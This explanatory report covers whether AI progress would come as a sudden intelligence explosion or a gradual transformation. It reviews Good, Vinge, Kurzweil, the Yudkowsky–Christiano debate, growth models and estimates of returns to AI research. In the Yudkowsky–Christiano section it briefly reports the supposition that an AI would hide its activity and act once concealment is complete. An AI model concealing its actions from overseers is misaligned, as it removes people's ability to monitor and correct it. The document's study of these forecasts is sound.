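# Sudden intelligence explosion or gradual, many-sided transformation: how AI progress unfolds and how its pace is perceived

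## What are the two pictures of AI's future, and where do they differ?

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the world disagree about how this will happen, and most of their forecasts resemble one of two pictures. In the first, usually called an intelligence explosion, AI systems become good enough at AI research to design their own successors. Each successor does this work better than the last, and within a short time the systems far surpass human ability. In the second, which this report calls gradual plural transformation, AI spreads much as steam power and electricity did. Many firms, governments and professions build, buy and adapt many different systems over years or decades, and nobody can later identify a single day when the world changed.

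The best-known clash between the two took place on a blog in 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the long dispute, Hanson compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways without any single moment when "industrialization happened". Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Both men expected an enormous change but disagreed about how it would unfold, which involves several things that can vary separately.

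### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good published the classic case for an explosion in 1965. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the central passage, which runs as follows:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
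3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good was hopeful about this. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early (quoted on organism.earth). He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. That date has passed, but his argument does not depend on it.

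The loop in the passage is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term whenever AI helps build its successors, from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and whether the loop fizzles out or runs away. Ord also states explicitly what Good only implied, that one system designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on.

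Machines that design better machines do not necessarily produce an explosion. If every improvement makes the next one harder to find, the gains can shrink each round until progress nearly stops, even though each machine is still slightly better than its maker. Good's definition doesn't rule this out, so his "unquestionably" is too strong. Whether the process accelerates depends on its growth equation and on how much progress a unit of research effort produces.

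Good starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything. He also makes no claim in the passage about the years before it, when systems that are good at some research tasks and poor at others work alongside human researchers. Much of the present disagreement is about those years.

In an earlier version of the idea, Good (1962) proposed that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but one at the level of "the baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. One could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, at which point there would be "an explosive development in science". If a mind like Newton's is only slightly harder to build than an ordinary human one, machines will cross the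 human range quickly, and society will get little practice with AI that is about as able as a person.

### How the explosion became "the singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. His 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close interfaces between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected rapid change because humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which often limits how quickly other animals adapt. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. Vinge wrote that he would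 be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge found the word "singularity" in Stanislaw Ulam's 1950s paraphrase of a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, about technology accelerating toward a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. He also did not believe such a machine would meet Good's condition of docility, because it would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If the singularity did not happen, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work needed to keep improving it.

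The inventor Ray Kurzweil also used the word "singularity", but his argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) started from the long record of technology instead of a machine that designs machines. He argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress itself grows. He estimated that this rate doubles about every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. He expected people to merge with their machines along the way. He called the outcome a "rupture in the fabric of human history", but added that mathematically there is no rupture, since growth rates remain finite, if extraordinarily large. His singularity is a very steep stretch of a smooth curve, which looks like a break only to people with present-day minds.

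That leaves one word with three meanings.

In mathematics, the relevant kind of singularity is a vertical asymptote, a definite date by which the quantity in a model has passed every finite level. Ord uses the word only in this sense and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The model must stop matching the world before that date, because some limit it leaves out takes over.

Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a limit on what forecasters can know, a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge (2005) later pointed out in the lecture notes *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that nothing has to become infinite at that point.

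In its loosest sense, the singularity is a period of upheaval that people live through. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), Kurzweil defined it as "a future period" in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human life.

These can easily occur separately. Steady exponential growth can bring upheaval without an asymptote, and a single unforeseen invention can surprise every forecaster without a self-improving loop. Yudkowsky (2007) complained of writers who mashed such ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools, accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself), and argued that their modest claims support one another while their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a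 chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Nobody could make such a prediction under the strong event horizon thesis, and the old pace would not continue under the strong intelligence explosion thesis, because faster minds would be designing the chips.

### Four questions in one contrast

"Takeoff" is a more useful term for the disputed period, the transition from AI that is useful to AI far beyond human ability. "Fast takeoff" usually evokes the whole first picture and "slow takeoff" the whole second one, but the two terms combine four separate questions.

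**Is progress continuous or discontinuous?** A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, and its natural measure is years of progress at the earlier rate. A system that makes ten years of that progress at once is a ten-year discontinuity. Progress without such jumps can still be alarmingly steep. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares it to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. In Davidson's model, AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. People had called this forecast a "slow takeoff", a label Davidson considers a misnomer.

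**How long does it take?** In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In his 2005 notes, Vinge similarly distinguished soft takeoffs from hard ones. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may dispute its beginning and end. A hard takeoff has no obvious precursors and is over in perhaps less than 100 hours. Vinge put Kurzweil on the soft side.

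**Does it happen in one system or in many?** One project might get far ahead of the others, or dozens might advance together. This question is logically separate from speed, since several laboratories with similar methods could all accelerate in the same year. But the two are linked in practice. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap in ability between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and a long takeoff gives the rival time to catch up.

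**Does it happen in laboratories or in society?** Ability can rise inside a company long before anyone outside uses it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention through products into everyday use, has its own speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised, treats takeoff and diffusion as distinct points of disagreement. According to the report, gradualists generally expect the two to move together, while believers in rapid takeoff think they could proceed at different speeds. An intelligence explosion might also need more than a laboratory. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software intelligence explosion, which better algorithms alone sustain, from one that also needs AI to improve chip technology,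 and from a "full-stack" one that needs AI to speed up chip production as well. Each round of software improvement takes as long as training a new model, but each round of improvement in chip production has to wait for new factories, so a full-stack explosion could hardly go unnoticed by the public.

### Why "slow" is still very fast

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that people could check against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

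World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which is a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in eight years would take about 9% annual growth, doubling in four years about 19%, and doubling in one year 100%. Even in a slow takeoff, then, the global economy would grow more than six times as fast as it does today during the four-year doubling, before accelerating further. Bostrom's definitions could easily class the same events as a "moderate" takeoff. Christiano's definition of "slow" requires an intermediate stage large enough to show up in economic statistics.

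Past economic growth mostly passes this test. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found only one fairly clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a likely one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. Estimates for such remote times are rough, and two prehistoric cases are weak evidence about AI, but the rarity of exceptions makes the four-to-one pattern seem normal for economic growth.

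Passing the test would not necessarily give people much warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, AI output triples every year, and human output stays at 1. Four years before AI output equals human output, it is 1/81, about 1% of the total. The economy then grows by roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in successive years, taking total output from 1.01 to 2. In the following year AI output rises from 1 to 3 and the total doubles to 4. The four-year rise is just short of a doubling, but a little ordinary human growth would complete it, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. Yet growth in the first two of those four years would look like a boom. If AI output grew somewhat faster than threefold a year, the same smooth process would count as fast.

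### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Responding to Christiano's essay in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky says he expects world output to keep growing at around 5% a year until the world ends abruptly, with no period of spectacular growth first. He grants that some underlying quantity will always turn out to have been continuous, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but had no comparable effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's design but no space programme. He gives other reasons why the intermediate stage might never show up in economic statistics. Regulators can hold back self-driving cars for years, and designing a vaccine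 in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval takes up most of the time. An AI that expects to hide only 95% of what it is doing will wait, and may act once it is certain of hiding everything. He also points to recursive self-improvement, a process humans have no experience of.

Christiano argues that people will be able to build a very powerful AI before they can build an incredibly powerful one, and that somebody will build and use the earlier system because it will already be valuable. He gives little weight to the comparison with chimpanzees and humans. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a large gain in abilities that had been of little use to them. Companies will be trying to make AI useful all along, so he thinks they will not leave such a large gap unfilled. He also expects AI that is mediocre at improving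 AI to come before AI that is great at it, so progress will already have sped up by the time the better system arrives. He still expects runaway growth, and so an intelligence explosion, in the end. He is not certain that the path to it will be gradual, and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

The two pictures differ on whether usefulness rises in step with the underlying technology. Yudkowsky's examples show that it sometimes does not, but they cannot show how often, because he picked them for being abrupt. One could find the frequency by counting such breaks in the historical record. Christiano's test has a different weakness, which is that it measures progress by economic output. If rules and habits keep capable systems out of the economy, he could be right about how ability grows and still lose the bet on output.

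With the four questions apart, the familiar positions turn out to be a few combinations among many.

| Combination | Time it takes | Where it shows first | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, in one project | Hours to a few years | In a laboratory; output stays on trend until the end | Yudkowsky |
| Fast but continuous | A few years | In research and the economy together | Davidson; Christiano, with a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff |
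| Smooth acceleration, people merging with machines | Decades | Across all technology | Kurzweil |
| Gradual, through many separate inventions | Decades or longer | In the economy | Hanson |
| Sudden in the laboratory, slow in the economy | Weeks or months inside, far longer outside | In a laboratory | No single holder; Sarma and colleagues describe it as a worry that some people have |
| Gradual in the laboratory, rapid in the economy | Years | In the economy | No named holder |

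Sarma and colleagues describe two further views that do not fit the table well. In the "persistent bottleneck" view, a decade or more might separate AI that can do all research and development from AI that is truly superintelligent, because ideas get harder to find or hardware and data run short. Economic sceptics may accept that very able AI is close but still expect institutions to take decades to absorb it. The main example Sarma and colleagues give of such sceptics is the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology".

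Working out which combination is under way requires a measure of AI ability, and two are in common use, though neither measures diffusion. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The evaluation organisation METR measures a time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a human professional, that an AI system completes on its own at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a two-hour horizon means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

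The choice of scale can also determine whether progress appears to have a break. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Although the growth rate is constant, the year it rises from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a third-tier journal, while the year it rises from 66 to 200 changes everything.

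## When does self-improvement produce a break instead of fast growth?

Whether recursive self-improvement stalls, settles into steady growth or runs away depends largely on how much faster a system improves once it has become more able. Ord starts from an equation that several recent models of the process share:

rate of improvement = k × A^p

Here A is some measure of ability, k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2 to the power p, so p determines the shape of the curve.

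If p is 0, more able systems improve no faster than less able ones, and ability rises in a straight line. If p is 0.5, doubling ability raises the rate of improvement by only 41%, so each year's gain is larger than the last but percentage growth keeps falling. If p is 1, the rate doubles whenever ability doubles, so percentage growth stays constant and the curve is exponential. If p is above 1, percentage growth keeps rising. This is hyperbolic growth, and its curve has a vertical asymptote.

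Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same distinction using elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up as ability rises, even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. They use "intelligence explosion" only when ability becomes infinite in finite time, a much stricter definition than Good's. In the equation above, any p greater than 1 produces both. Under other equations, growth can keep accelerating without ability becoming infinite in finite time.

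### A worked example

Suppose k is 1, time is measured in years and ability starts at 2. The table shows the results of four rules for the rate of improvement. The third, A log A, uses the natural logarithm and does not belong to the "A to the power p" family.

| Rate of improvement | 6 months | 1 year | 1.4 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A^0.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| A | 3.3 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 40 |
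| A log A | 3.1 | 6.6 | 16.6 | 1.1 million |
| A^1.5 | 4.8 | 23 | 19,800 | none: asymptote at 1.41 years |

After six months the four curves are still close together, and the A log A curve is behind the exponential. Most of the difference appears later. The p = 1.5 curve takes a year to go from 2 to 23 and less than five more months to reach 19,800.

Its asymptote arises because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Ability takes 5.0 months to double from 2 to 4, then 3.5 months to reach 8 and 2.5 months to reach 16. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 17 months, or 1.41 years, in total. The exponential takes 8.3 months for every doubling, so its total time has no limit.

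The date of the asymptote is very sensitive to p. With p = 2, it would come after six months, and with p = 1.1, after just over nine years.

The same reasoning works for any rule. If f(A) is the rate of improvement at ability A, climbing a small step takes the height of the step divided by f(A), just as a journey takes distance divided by speed. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A), which is the area under its curve. If that area is finite, the graph of ability over time has a vertical asymptote, and the area is the time until it arrives. If the area is infinite, there is no asymptote. Ord calls the requirement of a finite area the blow-up condition. It also requires f(A) to stay above zero at every level from the start upward, since otherwise progress would stop.

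Growth at a rate of A log A fails the condition, although it eventually outpaces every exponential. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A does. Successive doublings take 8.3, 4.9, 3.5 and 2.7 months and keep shrinking towards zero, but too slowly for their total time to stay finite. The first n doublings take log(n + 1) years, which is about 2.4 years for ten doublings and 6.9 years for a thousand. Ability would then be enormous but still finite, as it would be at every later date.

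It is unclear whether anything in AI follows such a rule, but Ord suggests one way it could. If there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work, their combined output is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil used the same reasoning in 2003 and preferred this form because it has no asymptote. Ord concedes that the gap between p = 1 and all higher values is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of it. He would consider the A log A case of little importance if the equation were all that mattered.

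### Generation time

The equation assumes that every gain in ability speeds up research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train, test and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

A microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker works the same way. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps about that long. These steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe the howl well. In AI the steps can last months or years, and a smooth curve can then be badly wrong.

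Suppose that ability starts at 2 again and that each cycle lasts a year and adds the square of current ability. Ability goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule reaches its asymptote after six months, before the first cycle ends. Yearly cycles never produce an asymptote, however large the gains, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true whenever cycles have some minimum length, even a day.

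Self-improvement can produce a break when each cycle is shorter than the last. If the first cycle takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, infinitely many fit into 24 months. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a process in 1985. In his model, AI takes over the work that keeps Moore's law going, so every doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of that work and halves the time to the next doubling.

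Self-improvement produces a break only if its cycles shorten fast enough. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth lasting 12/n months, the total time grows without limit, and the first million cycles take about 14 years. If the nth lasts 12/n² months instead, infinitely many cycles take only about 20 months in total. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this difference between linear and quadratic speed-ups in his own version of Solomonoff's model.

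Ord proves that ability has an asymptote exactly when infinitely many cycles take a finite total time and the gains add up without limit. A gain of just 1 per cycle is enough if the cycles shorten quickly enough, but even astronomically large gains produce no asymptote if the cycles shorten only as 1/n.

This makes doubling times a poor guide to whether growth will reach an asymptote. If a laboratory has yearly cycles and its successive models are 2, 4 and 16 times as able as the one before, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then 3. These are the same figures as in the series that ends after 24 months, yet three years have passed, and there will be no asymptote unless the cycles themselves get shorter. Ord argues that once cycles take time, growth that beats every exponential without reaching an asymptote becomes the default, although it looked like a curiosity in the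 continuous equation.

AI researcher Mikhail Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also supports the point about cycle length. It compares how strongly a gain in ability raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. When the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, a small gain grows over successive cycles. More researchers or computing power can speed this up, but only up to a limit, because in each cycle the gain can grow at most by a factor equal to the ratio. With a ratio of 2 and a half-year cycle, the gain can double no faster than every six months.

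Self-improvement can produce what people would experience as a break even when each cycle takes a fixed time and growth has no asymptote. Burtsev ran several scenarios with the delay fixed at half a year. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, halfway to the limit of current methods, and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. Going from AGI to superintelligence took 72 years without feedback, but with very strong feedback it took about five and a half months, slightly less than one cycle. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths for illustration and had no data to estimate them from, so these figures are not forecasts.

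### How short can a cycle get?

The most obvious obstacle is the time it takes to train a new model. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that a training run for a leading model takes about three months. Companies normally use gains in training efficiency to train more capable models in the same time, but he argues that they could use them to shorten the run instead. If training became twice as efficient, a company could train an equally capable model in half the time, provided that it could spread the work over enough chips at once.

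He roughly estimates that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If one more doubling goes into shortening training runs, the number rises to six. This lowers p in the growth equation from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is still above 1. Retraining matters most in the fastest scenarios. In a very aggressive one, where a single doubling would have been enough, the number rises to two and p falls from 2 to 1.5.

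Davidson also simulated what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, and there retraining caused a longer delay than in his first estimate. In one version, software efficiency went to infinity in about 5 months if models needed no retraining, 10 months if the first training run lasted 30 days, and 16 months if it lasted 100. The simulation starts with long training runs and very fast research, whereas his first estimate assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along. Retraining would therefore delay progress more if research were automated suddenly than if it were automated gradually.

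Forethought concludes that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion but not block it. Ord accepts that training times could fall substantially but expects them to reach a minimum. They disagree less than it seems, since Forethought's Davidson also expects other limits to stop the process before it reaches infinity. It is still unclear how much AI ability would increase before training runs stopped getting shorter.

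So far, training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, written when Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were among the largest models, estimated that their length was growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year and projected that frontier runs could last a full year by around 2029. The shortening Davidson describes would reverse this trend. The trend doesn't refute him, though, because developers who want the most capable model have good reason to train for as long as they can.

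Shorter training runs would also leave much of the development cycle unchanged. As Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the run that produces a named model follows a long process in which companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. If new ideas need large experiments, faster AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental computing power among the inputs that could limit the loop, along with human labour, data and the computing power for training and for running the AI researchers. A shortage of any of these could reduce the elasticity as ability rises, so an acceleration that sustains itself for a while may be only a growth spurt.

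Data may become a problem particularly once AI exceeds human level. Developers now improve training data by drawing on human work, for example by paying experts to demonstrate how they solve problems. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this will no longer work once AI surpasses the experts, and that AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists. The paper predicts that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts, can already produce data of superhuman quality.

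Chips have the longest improvement cycles. According to Ord, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Each of the fast cycles improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they are unlikely to make up for the slow ones. An agent that kept rewriting its scaffold around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of useful changes.

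Launch dates are weak evidence of how quickly AI improves itself. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 30 September and 18 November 2026, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. But a company can develop several models at the same time, and the second to be released may not depend on the first. The generation time, which is the time between a gain in ability and the better successor it helps to produce, may be much longer than the gap between two launches.

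### Why the curve would bend before the asymptote

A hyperbolic model has to fail before its asymptote, but it can still be useful if it predicts part of AI progress better than an exponential does. An exponential can describe a population's early growth very well, even though the population later levels off. Likewise, a hyperbola could describe AI progress well for a short time and over a huge range of ability.

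A minimum generation time could end hyperbolic growth even if ability itself had no ceiling. Once cycles stopped getting shorter, a fixed gain per cycle would produce linear growth, and a fixed percentage gain would produce exponential growth. Ord finds the exponential case plausible and sketches how such an explosion might unfold. Progress is at first exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles shorten and the growth rate climbs. When cycles can shorten no further, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as ability approaches a ceiling.

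That ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence. Even the best possible silicon chips or neural networks may fall well short of what other designs could achieve, and training data may contain too little about some subjects. The first system may also have weaknesses that its successors never overcome. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels. In Burtsev's model, self-amplification stops as research approaches the limit of a given set of methods, because the remaining improvements become too hard to find. A new architecture or a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and restart self-amplification, so there might be several bursts with slower periods between them.

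Self-improvement could still be fast and dangerous without a break. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring what would otherwise have been a decade of progress.

### Labour or intelligence?

Many of the models behind these results measure something narrower than intelligence. They build on work by the economist Charles Jones, in which two effects slow research. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some duplicate each other's work. Each discovery also makes the next one harder. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress is therefore slower than exponential.

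To apply this to AI, economists let A be computational efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power provides. More efficient software then means more AI researchers on the same chips, which raises the exponent from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how well research output keeps up with the number of researchers. If β were 0.5 and λ were 0.7, the exponent would rise from 0.5 to 1.2, and growth that had been slowing would become hyperbolic. This happens only if λ is larger than β, and the available estimates are uncertain.

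In this model, the amount of work that AI can do explodes while each AI worker stays as intelligent as before, so Ord calls it a labour explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was the better use of their labour. The bound applies to the speed of the process, not to what the workers could achieve. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where no such check exists, even unlimited labour of the present kind might not be enough. In Ord's view, researchers still need to model an actual intelligence explosion.

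Telling a break from fast growth would require a measure of intelligence, and the choice of measure affects the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking a logarithm does not add or remove a vertical asymptote, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

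Some changes of scale can make gradual improvement look like a break. Suppose a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until one day it makes none. Its success rate reaches 100%, while the average time between its failures goes to infinity. Ord argues that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, but the system might still be a poor learner or lack creativity.

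All this makes it hard to recognise an explosion while it is happening. If some measure of ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued for a year, ability would reach about 310 times its starting level. The curve would have no asymptote, meaning a date at which ability becomes infinite, though many people would expect one, because growth rates that rise by a fixed amount each month remain finite at every date. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its entire future course, so measurements over a limited period cannot settle the question without strong assumptions about the curve's form. Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as only weak evidence for an explosion. Burtsev adds that progress can be rapid simply because companies spend more, and that a process that has just become self-amplifying may look ordinary at first.

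Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the later reinforcement learning stage. If these times stopped getting shorter while ability kept rising, there would be good reason to expect very fast growth without an asymptote. However, the reported times could not be used to prove that an asymptote was coming.

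## Is the self-improvement loop strong enough to run away?

Since 2025, several researchers have tried to estimate how strong the loop is. Most of their estimates concern whether progress in software alone would speed up or slow down if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the point when AI can already do all AI research, so more efficient software enlarges the research workforce. They summarise this feedback with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

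Suppose that r is 2, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency twice, and that researchers never duplicate each other's work. After one doubling of research, the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but four times as many researchers finish it in half the time. If r is 1, the work and the workforce both double, so each doubling of research takes as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, the work doubles but the workforce grows by only 41%, so each doubling of research takes 41% longer than the one before and progress slows.

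The growth exponent p crosses 1 at the same point as r. If λ is again how well research output keeps up with the number of researchers, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, then p = 1 + λ − β and r = λ / β, so both equal 1 when λ equals β. Above that point, the same r can correspond to different values of p. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.4 and p is 1.2, and the pace of progress doubles after five doublings of efficiency. If λ is 0.14 and β is 0.1, r is still 1.4 but p is only 1.04, and the pace doubles after 25 doublings of efficiency. An estimate of r therefore shows whether growth accelerates but gives little idea of how sharply.

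Researchers can estimate r without estimating λ and β separately. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson calculated this ratio across several fields of software and got a range of 1 to 4. Three other works estimate r for particular fields: *Estimating Idea Production* by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* by Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025). Tadepalli compares these estimates with a new one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

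| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

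Most of these ranges include the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is the most favourable to an explosion and covers the most relevant kind of software, but its lower end is barely above 1.

### Capability and efficiency

Estimates of r treat research labour as interchangeable, so that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Tadepalli illustrates the problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the standard model were right, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

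Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on the tasks it can already do, per unit of computing power used to run models rather than train them. Doing an already automated task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task.

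Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks at almost no cost. Human researchers can then concentrate on the other half, but their work still limits total output. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can make up for another, research output could never exceed about 5.9 times what human researchers would achieve alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times. If no task could make up for any other, the ceilings would be 2 and 10 times. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slow parts of a process increasingly determine its cost and speed as other parts become cheap.

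Capability without efficiency also does not make the loop run away, because automating more tasks spreads the same computing power over more work. If a laboratory's chips can supply as much AI labour as its human staff, total research can at most double, even if AI can do every task.

An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and the slower one sets the pace. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the underlying technology improves by 1%, μ the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and σ the ease of substitution between tasks. The two conditions are:

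efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

In this model, an intelligence explosion doesn't require research to be fully automated. The share of research that only humans can do keeps shrinking without reaching zero, and whether an explosion follows depends on how fast it shrinks. This makes the theory easier to test than one that begins after full automation, because people can already try to measure the speed of automation.

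Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency and finds that it grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The main estimate tracks the fall in computing power that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff, a ratio of 1.07. Using only the main efficiency estimate would give a ratio of about 1.36.

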